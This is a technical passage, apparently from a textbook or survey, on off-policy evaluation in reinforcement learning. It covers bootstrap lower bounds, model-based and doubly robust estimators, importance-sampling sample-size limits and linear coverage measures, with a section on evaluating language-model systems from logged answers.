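For the 100 shifts above, the 95% point of the redrawn estimates is about 8.0, so this bound is 7.13 − 0.83, or about 6.3 instead of 6.4. Most of the later theory uses this form, but its name varies between papers. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) calls it the bias-corrected bootstrap, and *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) calls the corresponding interval a percentile interval.

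The other remedy is the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa. It still reads the bound off the sorted list, but it changes the position from $\delta$ to

$$\delta' = \Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z_\delta}{1 - a\,(z_0 + z_\delta)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\delta = \Phi^{-1}(\delta)$, which is −1.645 for 5%. The correction $z_0$ comes from the share of redrawn estimates that lie below the original. If that share is one half, $z_0$ is zero. The acceleration $a$ measures skewness, and the evaluator computes it by leaving out each observation in turn and seeing how much the mean changes. With $z_0 = a = 0.1$, as moderately skewed data might give, $\delta'$ is about 0.108, and the bound is roughly the 216th lowest of 2,000 values instead of the 100th.

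This correction is meant for weighted returns, which have a long upper tail. A sample with none of the rare heavy weights gives too low an estimate, so an uncorrected lower bound is often lower than necessary. Thomas and colleagues tested BCa on samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a skewed gamma distribution. Over 100,000 trials, its error rate stayed around 5% at every sample size. A bound based on Student's t-test was too conservative on small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. Their exact bound had no errors.

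Thomas and colleagues describe the gamma distribution's tail as similar to that of weighted returns. But the gamma distribution's skewness is about 1.4, while the skewness of the machine's ordinary weighted returns is about 45. The test is therefore encouraging for policies that differ a little from the logging policy, but less informative about a case like the always-fast policy. They do warn that BCa can exceed the allowed error rate for some distributions.

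All these corrections address errors that the redrawn samples reproduce on a smaller scale. They cannot detect a variable missing from the model, because the models fitted to the redrawn samples lack it too.

### A new model for every sample, or one model for all

Hanna and colleagues use two estimators in their procedure. MB-Bootstrap ("MB" for model-based) fits a new transition model to every redrawn sample, simulates the evaluation policy in it, and uses the average simulated return as $\hat V_b$. A single bound therefore requires fitting 2,000 models. The spread of the resulting estimates reflects uncertainty in the fitted transition probabilities, but only within the chosen kind of model.

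WDR-Bootstrap uses the weighted doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model's predictions and corrects them with reweighted records. The evaluator can use an existing simulator as the model, fit one model to all the records and use it for every redrawn sample, or fit a new model for each sample. The third option also requires computing a new value function 2,000 times. Hanna and colleagues chose the second option to save computation.

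Because WDR-Bootstrap fits its model only once, its bound leaves out the uncertainty of fitting the model. This matters little in large samples when the evaluator knows the old policy's probabilities, because an error in the model then changes the noise of the doubly robust estimate but hardly affects its average. In small samples it can matter a lot. Suppose a state-action pair appears only once in the records. A tabular model fitted to them predicts the recorded outcome with certainty, so the one-step error there is zero in every redrawn sample, and WDR-Bootstrap treats the transition as fully known. MB-Bootstrap refits the model to each redrawn sample. About 37% of those samples lack the pair, and the models fitted to them fall back on the evaluator's assumption about untried actions.

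For the machine, a typical WDR-Bootstrap lower bound from 1,000 shifts is about 6.3, compared with 6.9 for MB-Bootstrap with a correct model. If the model omits the previous speed, the WDR-Bootstrap bound stays nearly the same, but the MB-Bootstrap bound would settle above the true value.

### Mountain Car and CliffWorld

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on two problems, always with $\delta = 0.05$ and $B = 2{,}000$. For each number of trajectories, they generated many independent data sets, computed every method's bound on each, and counted how often the bound lay above the true value. They obtained the true value by running the evaluation policy a million times.

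The first problem was Mountain Car, which gives a penalty of one point per step. The behaviour policy accelerated left, right or not at all with equal probability. The evaluation policy was mediocre and needed about 35 steps. Hanna and colleagues held each action for four updates of the simulation, which shortened the horizon to 100 steps and kept the importance weights from varying even more. They divided positions and velocities into discrete cells and fitted tabular models. They used 400 data sets for each sample size.

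In the second problem, CliffWorld, a point mass moves among cliffs. The reward decreases in proportion to the mass's distance from the goal and the force it uses, and there is a large penalty for falling. The evaluation policy was a hand-written controller with random noise added to its actions, and the behaviour policy was the same controller with more noise. Hanna and colleagues used both the linear regression, which can represent the true dynamics, and the deliberately wrong polynomial one. They used 100 data sets for each sample size.

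The comparison methods were bootstrap bounds on the four reweighting estimators, with the BCa correction. Hanna and colleagues first rescaled returns and rewards for these methods to lie between 0 and 1. Most importance weights are close to zero and pull the estimate towards zero. When every return is negative, zero is better than any return the policy can achieve, so this pull makes the policy look too good. After rescaling, zero is the worst possible return, so the pull makes the estimate cautious. In preliminary runs without rescaling, the bounds were overconfident.

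In Mountain Car, both new methods approached the true value with fewer trajectories than any reweighting method, and their average bounds were about equal. With small data sets, weighted per-decision importance sampling gave a tighter bound than MB-Bootstrap, but with more data both new methods gave tighter bounds than it did. Their error rates were well below the allowed 5%, but this did not make their bounds looser, because estimates that vary little can be both tight and rarely wrong. With only two trajectories, however, error rates could exceed 5% for every method.

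In CliffWorld, the results depended on the model. With linear regression, WDR-Bootstrap gave a tight bound from the start and then improved it. The wrong polynomial model underestimated the policy's value, so MB-Bootstrap quickly settled on a bound that was too low, and more trajectories could not close the gap. The wrong model also hurt WDR-Bootstrap, whose bound was looser than that of plain weighted per-decision importance sampling until the data sets grew large. Hanna and colleagues suspect that errors in the model's value functions added variance, and they call for more study because such errors are certain to occur in any continuous problem.

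### How much the error rates prove

The paper concludes that all methods correctly approximate the 5% error rate. With the 100 data sets used for CliffWorld, however, an observed rate near 5% has a margin of about ±4 points. A method with a true error rate of 10% would make nine errors or fewer in 45% of such experiments. The 400 data sets for Mountain Car narrow the margin to about ±2 points. Both experiments are large enough to expose a method that fails a third of the time, but the CliffWorld experiment can hardly distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 8%.

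The comparison of tightness has a different limitation. Hanna and colleagues averaged only the valid bounds, those at or below the true value. This is reasonable because bounds that are too high raise the average and would make a method that often produces them look tight. But someone using the method cannot discard the invalid bounds. Excluding them makes almost no difference where errors are rare, as in most of Mountain Car. With two or three trajectories, errors are more common, so the averages need to be read together with the error rates.

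The low error rates in Mountain Car are also partly due to the assumption that an untried action leaves the car where it is, which is about the worst outcome in this problem. With fewer records, the model used this assumption more often and the bound was lower. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge this negative bias and mention it as a reason why MB-Bootstrap did no better than WDR-Bootstrap. The bias must also have kept some bounds from being too high. Such errors would have been much harder to avoid if the model had assumed that untried actions work well.

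The wrong model in CliffWorld also happened to underestimate the new policy's performance, so neither experiment tested MB-Bootstrap with a model that overestimates it, which Hanna and colleagues name as the more dangerous case. The experiments do show that when the model is accurate or underestimates performance, a bootstrap bound based on it needs far fewer trajectories to be useful than a bound based on weights alone.

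### Which method to use when

Hanna and colleagues end with recommendations:

| Situation | Recommended bound |
|---|---|
| The model predicts held-out records well, with errors weighted towards the new policy | MB-Bootstrap |
| Model quality is unknown, or the dynamics are hard to model | WDR-Bootstrap |
| Model error is high and safety matters most | Bootstrap on ordinary or per-decision importance sampling, with rescaled returns |
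| The application needs a strict guarantee and has the data for it | Exact bounds |
| The evaluation policy is deterministic, or nobody knows the behaviour policy | MB-Bootstrap |

WDR-Bootstrap is not the safest of Hanna and colleagues' methods because its estimate, like other weighted estimates, can be biased towards the old policy's value in small samples. They consider this bias harmless when the only question is whether to replace the old policy. The lower bound should still fall below the old policy's value, so the evaluator would not switch.

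The argument depends on the bias moving the estimate no further than the old policy's value, but a model that overrates the new policy could push the estimate past that value.

Kostrikov and Nachum later tested the bootstrap with a doubly robust estimator, along with other older methods, on Frozen Lake, a small grid problem with slippery ground. Most of these methods gave intervals that contained the true value far too often or far too rarely. On simulated robots, the doubly robust intervals were worse than those from importance sampling, which were already poor. These results make WDR-Bootstrap look less safe as a default for an unfamiliar problem, though they don't refute the CliffWorld results.

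The last row of the table covers the cases in which weights are of little or no use. The evaluator has to rely on the model in these cases, but she cannot check it with the recommended measure, the weighted prediction error, because that needs weights too. Hanna and colleagues call the lack of unbiased bounds for these cases in continuous problems a gap in the literature. They expected to encounter it in robotics, where data are scarce, policies are often deterministic, demonstrations come from people whose policies are unknown, and the dynamics are hard to model.

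In a conference talk in May 2017, Hanna and colleagues listed blending the two methods and evaluating policies learned in simulation as next steps. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022), by other researchers, combines learning from fixed records with bootstrap lower bounds so that an engineer can track how good a policy is during training.

### When the bootstrap is valid

Hanna and colleagues did not prove that MB-Bootstrap's error rate approaches 5% as the amount of data grows. Such a proof is straightforward for importance sampling because the estimate is an average of independent numbers, the textbook case for the bootstrap. A model-based estimate depends on the records in a more complicated way, through fitted probabilities that are multiplied and added along simulated trajectories.

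Kostrikov and Nachum proved that the bootstrap interval's actual coverage approaches its stated coverage if rewards are bounded, the records are independently drawn transitions, and every state-action pair the new policy visits has a probability above some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ of appearing in any one record. The sample must also be large, because the gap between actual and stated coverage shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many records.

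Their third condition, sufficient data coverage, is the hardest to meet. The bootstrap requires an estimate that changes smoothly when the records change slightly, but a model-based estimate can jump. Suppose the evaluator's records contain a single case of two fast steps in a row, and the machine survived it. Samples that include the case give a break rate of zero and a value of 10. For the 37% of samples that miss it, she has to use her default guess, which could be anything, so the scatter depends mostly on that guess. Kostrikov and Nachum show that such jumps can occur even under the weaker condition common in earlier work, which limits how much more often any state-action pair occurs under the new policy than in the records. They concede that their condition almost never holds with continuous states or actions, so the theorem does not cover a problem like CliffWorld.

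They propose to smooth the jump by mixing the recorded frequencies with a prior guess:

$$\hat P^{\kappa}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\hat d(s,a,s') + \kappa\,P_{\text{prior}}(s' \mid s,a)}{\hat d(s,a) + \kappa}.$$

Here $\hat d$ is the share of the records that contain the pair or the transition, and $\kappa$ is a small positive number. Pairs with many records keep nearly their recorded probabilities, a pair whose share equals $\kappa$ gets the midpoint between the recorded and guessed probabilities, and a pair with no records gets the guess. With this change, the intervals are valid in large samples whatever the data coverage, but only for the value in the smoothed model, which differs from the true value if the guess is wrong.

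A second proposal deals with small samples, in which the redrawn estimates vary too little. With only one record, all redrawn samples are identical and the interval is a single point. Kostrikov and Nachum add two copies of every transition, one with its reward raised by a fixed amount and one with it lowered. By their theory, the amount must be at least $\sqrt{3/2}\,R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to compensate fully for the missing variation. With their discount factor of 0.999, that is over 1,200 times the largest reward. They instead used a quarter of the standard deviation of the observed rewards, because it worked well in their tests.

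On Frozen Lake, with 200 data sets for each sample size, the plain bootstrap's intervals contained the true value less often than the stated level, and far less often with fewer than 50 episodes. With noisy rewards, coverage was close to the stated level and usually a little above it.

This remedy works only if the uncertainty is in the rewards, or if the reward noise is large enough to cover the other uncertainty too. For the machine, a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation is about 0.04. If ten recorded shifts contain no breakdown, noise of that size can lower the bound from 10 to 9.6 at most, which is still above the true value of 7.13.

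Kostrikov and Nachum also ran tests on three simulated robots, using neural networks. Regularisation, which discourages extreme network weights, was essential, because the intervals from bootstrapped transition models diverged without it. Even with regularisation, some intervals were biased and missed the true value, as on the running robot HalfCheetah. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) generally did better than the transition models. Each test used only five random seeds, which is too few to measure whether a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time.

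### Redrawing whole trajectories

Kostrikov and Nachum's theorem requires independent transitions, but recorded transitions come in episodes, where what happens at one step affects the next. Hao and colleagues argue that the evaluator should therefore redraw whole episodes, as Hanna and colleagues had done. They compared redrawing episodes with redrawing single transitions on a cliff-walking grid, using 10,000 bootstrap samples for each method. The scatter of the estimates closely matched the true distribution of errors when they redrew episodes, but was irregular and wrong when they redrew single transitions.

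Their theorem concerns FQE with linear functions. As the number of episodes grows, the distribution of the redrawn estimates around the original estimate approaches the distribution of the original estimate around the true value. This is stronger than a result about intervals alone because it also justifies bootstrap estimates of variance, or of the correlation between the estimated values of two treatments. They also prove that no unbiased estimator has lower variance than this form of FQE in the long run.

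The result is relevant to learned models because linear FQE gives the same estimate as a corresponding fitted model. It assumes that the records cover all directions of the feature space and that the class of functions is complete, meaning that applying one step of the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. For the machine, features that ignore the previous speed would violate completeness.

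In experiments by Hao and colleagues, the 90% bootstrap intervals were much narrower than exact intervals based on importance sampling, even when the old and new policies were the same, and nearly as narrow as intervals computed from the true error distribution. The bootstrap intervals were too narrow with only ten episodes, and Hao and colleagues advise using the bootstrap with more than 50. They also draw each bootstrap sample from a small random subset of the episodes, such as 100 out of 10,000. Each fit then handles far fewer distinct records, which reduces the amount of computation that led Hanna and colleagues to fit a single model.

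### Regenerating trajectories from the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, also use the learned model to produce the new samples. They fit a tabular model to the records and simulate the *behaviour* policy in it to generate $n$ new trajectories. They then fit a second model to these trajectories and use it to estimate the evaluation policy's value. The difference between this estimate and the original one is one draw from the approximate error distribution, and many such draws give an interval.

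The simulation must use the behaviour policy because it aims to imitate the process that produced the records. If that policy is unknown, the evaluator can estimate it by counting how often each action occurs in each state. The simulated trajectories can combine pieces of different records, and the method also works when the records are fragments or single transitions, where resampling whole episodes is impossible.

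Wang and colleagues prove that the intervals reach the stated coverage as the number of trajectories grows. The proof applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and requires the behaviour policy to have a positive chance of reaching every state-action pair the evaluation policy uses, at every step. They name this overlap requirement as a limitation.

Their hardest test was a cliff-walking grid in which a step costs 1 point, a fall costs 50, and the walker often slips to a neighbouring square. The evaluation policy was close to optimal, and a more random policy made the records. For intervals with a stated coverage of 95%, they report the following interval coverage and average width:

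| Trajectories | Redrawn episodes | Redrawn transitions | Regenerated from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, width 944 | 99%, width 2,370 | 72%, width 687 |
| 100 | 99%, width 67 | 100%, width 264 | 86%, width 96 |
| 200 | 94%, width 5.6 | 90%, width 5.5 | 88%, width 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, width 3.5 | 95%, width 3.5 | 95%, width 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94%, width 2.5 | 95%, width 2.5 | 94%, width 2.5 |

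With 50 trajectories, the regenerated intervals missed the true value in 28 of 100 repetitions, although they were 687 points wide on average. Their widths must have varied greatly, with some data sets producing enormous intervals and others producing intervals short enough to miss. The 944-point intervals from redrawn episodes contained the true value about as often as they should, but they would be almost useless to an evaluator.

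Wang and colleagues conclude that regeneration consistently outperforms redrawn episodes when samples are small and the policies differ. The table supports this only for interval width, and at 100 trajectories it doesn't support it at all. Regeneration did better in their other test, a two-state problem with ten steps. With 100 trajectories, its intervals were about 11% narrower than those from redrawn episodes, and both methods' intervals contained the true value slightly more than 90% of the time.

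These figures come from 100 repetitions, with each interval computed from 100 generated samples, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The shortfall at 50 trajectories is too large to be due to chance.

The same table shows that, despite the warning against redrawing single transitions, doing so in this problem gave nearly the same intervals as redrawing whole trajectories when there were 200 or more trajectories. With few trajectories, it gave much wider intervals. If the state description is complete, errors at successive steps are uncorrelated, and the two methods should agree in large samples. If the state leaves out something that matters, as in the working-or-broken model, errors within a trajectory can be correlated, and only redrawing whole trajectories accounts for this.

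An evaluator who wants a lower bound also needs to know how often the interval's lower end was above the policy's true value. With 72% coverage, this could have happened in anywhere from 0% to 28% of the repetitions, and Wang and colleagues do not report the misses on each side separately.

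## Confident bounds that fail through the model or the sample

With 50 trajectories, the regenerated intervals of Wang, Li and colleagues missed the true value far too often, but their model was correct, and more trajectories fixed the problem. When the model is wrong, more trajectories make the bound worse. The evaluator's 95% lower bound may then be almost certain to be false, even if the records are accurate, the machine stays the same, and she tests only one policy.

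### A wrong model that errs upwards

The working-or-broken model, which leaves out the previous speed, values the always-fast policy at 8.25. Suppose the evaluator applies MB-Bootstrap to 1,000 coin-flip shifts with this model. Each redrawn sample has about 4,580 fast steps and 200 breakdowns, so the fitted break rate hardly changes from one sample to the next. The estimated values have a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the 95% lower bound is about 8.07, which is above the true value of 7.13. The bound is also above the current policy's 7.79, so the evaluator approves a worse policy.

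The bootstrap has correctly measured how much the fitted value would vary between data sets. What fails is the assumption that the model can represent the machine. A normal approximation shows what happens as the records accumulate:

| Shifts | Typical 95% lower bound | Bound is valid | Worse policy approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.46 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 7.69 | 5% | 38% |
| 200 | 7.85 | under 1% | 60% |
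| 1,000 | 8.07 | almost never | over 99% |

With 100 shifts, the bound holds about 5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. In small samples, the margin for chance offsets some of the bias. At about 25 shifts the margin equals the bias, and the bound holds half the time. With more shifts, the bound holds less often because the margin keeps shrinking while the bias stays the same.

Such a model can overestimate or underestimate the new policy's value, depending on which policy takes more of the risk that the model leaves out. Suppose the operators had chosen fast 90% of the time, and the new policy alternates between fast and slow. It never runs two fast steps in a row, so it never breaks the machine, and its value is 8.5. The working-or-broken model, fitted to these records, has a break rate of about 0.077 and gives the new policy a value of about 7.05, below the old policy's 7.36. The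 evaluator therefore rejects a clear improvement, which is also a loss, but her lower bound still holds.

### Samples that miss the decisive shifts

Importance sampling doesn't require a model of the machine, but the records must include the shifts that supply most of the evaluated policy's value. Under the coin-flip policy, a shift of ten fast steps has a probability of 0.00042. Such shifts supply about 60% of the always-fast policy's value, but about 66% of samples of 1,000 shifts contain none of them.

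In samples without a ten-step shift, the ordinary importance sampling estimate averages about 2.8. It averages about 13 in samples with one such shift and about 23 in samples with two. Few samples of this size give an estimate near 7.13, although that is the exact average over all samples. Samples without a ten-step shift also understate the standard error, typically estimating it at 1.9 or less when the true value is 6.9.

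Redrawing cannot produce a shift that is missing from the records. Even if the records contain one such shift, 37% of the redrawn samples leave it out, and if they contain two, 14% leave out both. In either case the fifth percentile falls among the samples with no such shift, so the bound stays low. It usually takes at least three such shifts to push a percentile bound above 7.13, and only about 1% of data sets have that many. The bound therefore errs on the safe side. More data helps, but slowly, since the evaluator needs about 11,000 shifts for a 99% chance of seeing even one of this kind.

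This safety depends on non-negative returns. Suppose every shift has a fixed cost of 20. This lowers the value of both policies equally, to −12.87 for the always-fast policy and −12.21 for the coin-flip policy. But a missing shift now removes a loss from the estimate instead of a gain. About half of all samples of 1,000 contain no all-fast shift that lasts eight steps or more. In those samples, the estimate is about −7.4 with an apparent standard error of 1.8. The 95% lower bound is then near −10.4, which is above both true values, so the evaluator switches to the worse policy.

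Hanna and colleagues avoid this by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1, which in the machine example means adding the 20 back. Zero has to correspond to the lowest possible return, not the lowest recorded one. If it is set at the lowest recorded return, a rare disaster with an even lower return has a negative rescaled return, and leaving it out raises the estimate again.

### How many records importance sampling needs

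Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general answer to how many records are enough. In the notation used here, the number is roughly

$$n \approx \exp\big(D_{KL}(p_{\pi_e} \,\|\, p_{\pi_b})\big) = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{H \sim \pi_e}[\log \rho_L]\big),$$

where the exponent is the average logarithm of the weight over the *new* policy's trajectories. Well above this number the estimate is accurate. Well below it, there is a substantial chance that even the average of the weights, which should be 1, is far from 1.

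For the milder change, from choosing fast half the time to choosing it 60% of the time, the exponent is about 0.02 per step if breakdowns are ignored. An episode of 1,000 steps therefore needs roughly 560 million records. The mean squared weight for the same case is $10^{17}$, so a calculation based on variance would give a far larger requirement. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two results differ because a few rare, very large weights dominate the mean square, while averaging the logarithm of the weights reduces their influence.

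For the always-fast policy, the formula gives about 140 shifts, which is too few because a sample that size has only a 6% chance of containing a ten-step shift. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that their threshold is sharp only when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average. On always-fast shifts, the weights range from 4 to 1,024, and one standard deviation of their logarithms corresponds to a factor of about eight.

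Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, close this gap for estimates of a single event's probability. For the event "ten fast steps", their condition requires the expected number of such shifts in the records, $0.00042\,n$, to be large. If it is only moderate, the records may contain none, with probability $(1 - 0.00042)^n$, and the estimate is then zero. They also prove that importance sampling can fail where plain sampling succeeds if the event is much rarer in the records than under the target. Ten trial shifts under the always-fast policy would contain about as many shifts with ten fast steps as 10,000 coin-flip records.

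For a fixed number of records, these conditions also limit how far the new policy may differ from the old one, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out. An evaluator who can neither run a trial nor collect more records might therefore evaluate a policy that runs fast 60% of the time before evaluating one that always runs fast.

### The pull towards the old policy

Weighted estimators divide by the total weight, so a fixed cost of 20 per shift lowers the estimate by exactly 20 and adds no error. They can still fail when the sample is missing shifts. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, with too few records, the weighted estimate assigns probability exactly 1 to an event that almost never happens under the target distribution, namely that a trajectory has a small weight. The records contain only such trajectories, so they carry all the weight. For the machine, if the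 sample has no ten-step shifts, the weighted estimate of the chance of lasting ten fast steps is zero, when the true chance is 0.43.

If every record has a positive weight, small samples bias the weighted estimate towards the old policy's value. For example, a new policy that runs fast nine times in ten is worth about 7.36, but with one record from a coin-flip policy, the weighted estimate averages 7.79, which is 0.43 too high. More records reduce this bias, but the reduction depends on the effective sample size, which can be a tiny fraction of the number of records.

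Hanna and colleagues' argument that this bias is harmless applies only to the choice between keeping and replacing the old policy. An owner might accept slightly lower output in return for lower wages, and switch to any policy worth at least 7.5. The policy worth 7.36 should fail that test, but the bias can make it pass. The bias can also lead to the wrong choice between two new policies if it is larger for one of them.

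Even for the intended decision, the argument is about the estimate's average, while the evaluator acts on one bound. If the estimate is centred on 7.79, the bound stays below 7.79 in 95% of data sets only if its margin correctly reflects the estimate's scatter. With a single record, every bootstrap sample is the same, so the margin is zero. The bound then equals that shift's return, and more than three quarters of coin-flip shifts return over 7.79. This case is extreme, but bootstrap margins also tend to be too small when a few records have most of the weight.

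WDR-Bootstrap adds a further risk, because its estimate starts from a model. Suppose the evaluator takes the working-or-broken model from older records, which gives a starting estimate of 8.25, and corrects it with 20 new shifts. Only a shift that ran fast from the start and broke down before step ten can lower the estimate. About 4.5% of coin-flip shifts are like this, so 40% of samples of 20 have none. In those samples every correction is zero or positive, so every redrawn estimate is at least 8.25, and so is the "lower bound". The evaluator then switches to the worse policy with great confidence. The share of samples with no such shift falls to 10% with 50 shifts and 1% with 100. WDR-Bootstrap is free of model bias in the long run, as Hanna and colleagues say, but a small sample may lack the records needed to correct the model.

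### When similar states have to fill the gaps

A robot's records never contain every state its new policy will visit, so the evaluator has to rely on similar states. Evaluators commonly describe each state-action pair by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and assume that the new policy's value function is linear in them, $Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta$. The records can then omit some pairs as long as they determine $\theta$.

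Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that any off-policy evaluation method may need a number of records that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. This holds even if every policy's value function is linear in the features and the records cover all directions of the feature space well.

A simplified construction with one feature shows how small errors can grow this way. Each step has two states, one with feature 1/2 that appears in the records and one with feature 1 that only the new policy visits. Each recorded state leads to the unrecorded state of the next step, so its value depends on that state's value. Because value is linear in the feature, the unrecorded state is worth twice as much as the recorded state at the same step. An error in the last step's average reward therefore doubles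 with each step back toward the start, growing 1,024-fold over ten steps.

Two environments in which the new policy is worth 1 and 0 can therefore produce records that differ by only 1/1,024 in the average reward of the last step. If single rewards vary by about 1, telling the two apart takes on the order of a million records, and about a trillion for twenty steps. With fewer records, a lower bound clearly above zero cannot be reliable in both environments. If a method still reports a short interval, the precision must come from something other than the data, such as a penalty on large values of $\theta$. Kostrikov and Nachum relied on such penalties for their simulated robots.

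The records in this example do contain the only feature direction there is, so a simple check of data coverage would pass. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out what a better check should measure. They study LSTDQ, a standard method that estimates $\theta$ by solving a set of linear equations $A\theta = b$, with

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a)\,(\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,\phi(s',a'))^\top\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[\phi(s,a)\,r].$$

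They assume only that the new policy's own value function is linear. For large samples, and up to constants, the error is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = (1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\,\Sigma\,A^{-\top}\phi_0,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the new policy's average feature vector at the start and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ describes the spread of the recorded features.

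The coverage parameter $C$ depends on the linear rule that best predicts the next features from the present ones. Running this rule forward from $\phi_0$ and adding up the discounted features gives a vector, and $C$ is small if that vector lies where the records have plenty of data. In a discounted version of the one-feature example, the rule doubles the feature at every step. With a discount factor of 0.4, $C$ is 36, compared with 4 if the feature stayed constant, so the same accuracy takes nine times as many records. At a discount factor of 0.5, the sum diverges, $A$ has no inverse, and the guarantee no longer applies.

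Earlier work often used the smallest singular value of $A$ instead. Amortila and colleagues object that this value changes when the features are rescaled and doesn't depend on where episodes start. Under the stronger completeness assumption, their $C$ reduces to the usual measure of linear coverage. When the features group states together, $C$ matches the measure already known for that case.

But a good value of $C$ does not ensure an accurate estimate if the features are wrong. The working-or-broken model groups states only by whether the machine works. Under that grouping, the coin-flip records cover the always-fast policy very well, since they include a working machine running fast about 4.6 times per shift. The estimate is still 1.1 points too high, because the true value also depends on the previous speed.

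### Interval coverage measured on language-model logs

Companies that run language models face the same problem when they judge a new model or prompt from the old one's logged answers. Here the action is a whole answer, so the weight is a product over hundreds of words. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured how often 95% intervals contain the true quality of such systems.

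Landesberg and Narayan used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced the logs. The other four systems were a copy of it, the same model with a different prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model told to be unhelpful. A cheap model scored every answer, and GPT-5's scores served as the truth. They repeated each comparison with 50 random seeds for 25 combinations of sample size and number of GPT-5 scores available to the method. The rankings below include the unhelpful system, but the interval coverage does not.

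| Method | 95% intervals containing the true value | Pairs of systems ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap scores on new answers, uncorrected | 0% | 90.9% |
| Cheap scores on new answers, corrected with some GPT-5 scores | 85.0% | 91.8% |
| Logs with weighted importance sampling | 98.3% | 38.3% |
| Logs with stabilised weights | 99.1% | 47.1% |

The first row shows a case where the model was wrong despite plenty of data. The cheap scores were off by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the intervals were far too narrow to include that error. The logs-only intervals nearly always contained the true value because they were very wide, and the rankings were no better than guessing.

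The second row shows the same problem as WDR-Bootstrap, which fits one model and treats it as known. When Landesberg and Narayan ignored the uncertainty in the fitted correction, their intervals contained the true value in only 15% to 52% of cases. Refitting the correction in every bootstrap sample, with an adjustment for bias, raised coverage to between 93% and 99%.

The last row surprised them most. Their stabilising procedure raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the records to more than 80%, but the rankings stayed near chance. They attribute this to poor data coverage. Only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell in the region where the new system puts 90% of its answers, and they calculate that mismatch between the systems inflated the standard errors 24- to 61-fold. By their formula, though, shares of 19% to 49% account for a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1, so most of the inflation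 must come from how unevenly the weights vary within that region.

Some of the weights were also wrong. The copy of the logging model should have had equal weights and an effective sample size of 100%, but its effective sample size was 26%, so the recomputed probabilities of the recorded answers were unreliable. Stabilising makes the weights more equal. If they were all equal, the estimate for every new system would be the old system's average, and the systems could not be ranked. A high effective sample size can therefore mean that the weights contain little information about the new policy.

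### Diagnostics and their blind spots

The effective sample size is calculated from the weights in the records, so it doesn't account for weights that are missing. For 1,000 coin-flip shifts it should be about 2, but it is about 13 in the half of all samples that have no all-fast shift of eight steps or more. The absence of these shifts raises the effective sample size even though it makes the sample worse.

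The sample variance has the same fault. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, whatever the two distributions are. The size in their proof is about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. In a more practical example, they used records of 100 fair coin flips each to evaluate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated a quantity known to equal 1. For up to a million records, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and gave a false impression of the actual error.

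They suggest trusting the estimate only if the largest weight's share of the total is, on average, below a threshold such as 1%. In the machine example, meeting that threshold takes about 100,000 shifts, which is a sensible warning. But they also give a case where the check fails. Suppose the new policy produces one trajectory half the time, the old policy produces it once in a million, and all other trajectories have a weight of about 1/2. Until that trajectory turns up, all the weights are equal, so the largest share is tiny and the effective sample size is as large as it can be.

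The average weight would reveal the problem here, since it is 1/2 instead of 1. In the machine's bad samples it is about 0.47. This check takes little computation, but it requires the old policy's exact probabilities and does not work with normalised weights, which always add up to 1. It also cannot detect a rare disaster that has little weight but causes a large loss.

The weighted held-out error tests the model instead of the weights. In CliffWorld it was high for the wrong polynomial model, so it would have given Hanna and colleagues a reason not to use that model. But it only tests steps that the held-out records contain. Suppose a ninth fast step in a row always wrecks the gearbox, ends the shift and loses 20 points. The always-fast policy is then worth about −2.9. If the evaluator holds back 200 of her 1,000 shifts, there is a 76% chance that none of the 200 includes such a run. If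 none does, the model with the previous speed in its state passes the test, and MB-Bootstrap can still give a bound near 6.9.

Steier recommends fitting the value function and checking whether its Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon, which does not require weights. If the errors grow, the features are inadequate. For the working-or-broken model, however, the average error over all recorded fast steps is close to zero, because the fitted break rate is the average rate on those steps. The evaluator would have to split the steps by previous speed to see the fault.

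She can also make the model pessimistic, by assuming the worst outcome wherever the records have no data or by lowering the predictions where several fitted models differ. Assuming the worst outcome guards against missing data if she knows how bad that outcome is, but it also rejects many good policies that do something new. Lowering predictions where models differ is a weaker safeguard. Kostrikov and Nachum got poor confidence intervals from a set of models all trained on the full data, without redrawing. Neither form of pessimism helps with the working-or-broken model. Its only uncertain number is a break rate based on thousands of recorded fast steps, so there are no gaps to fill, models fitted to the same records make the same predictions, and the bound stays at 8.07.

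## Confident bounds that fail through the records or the choice of policy

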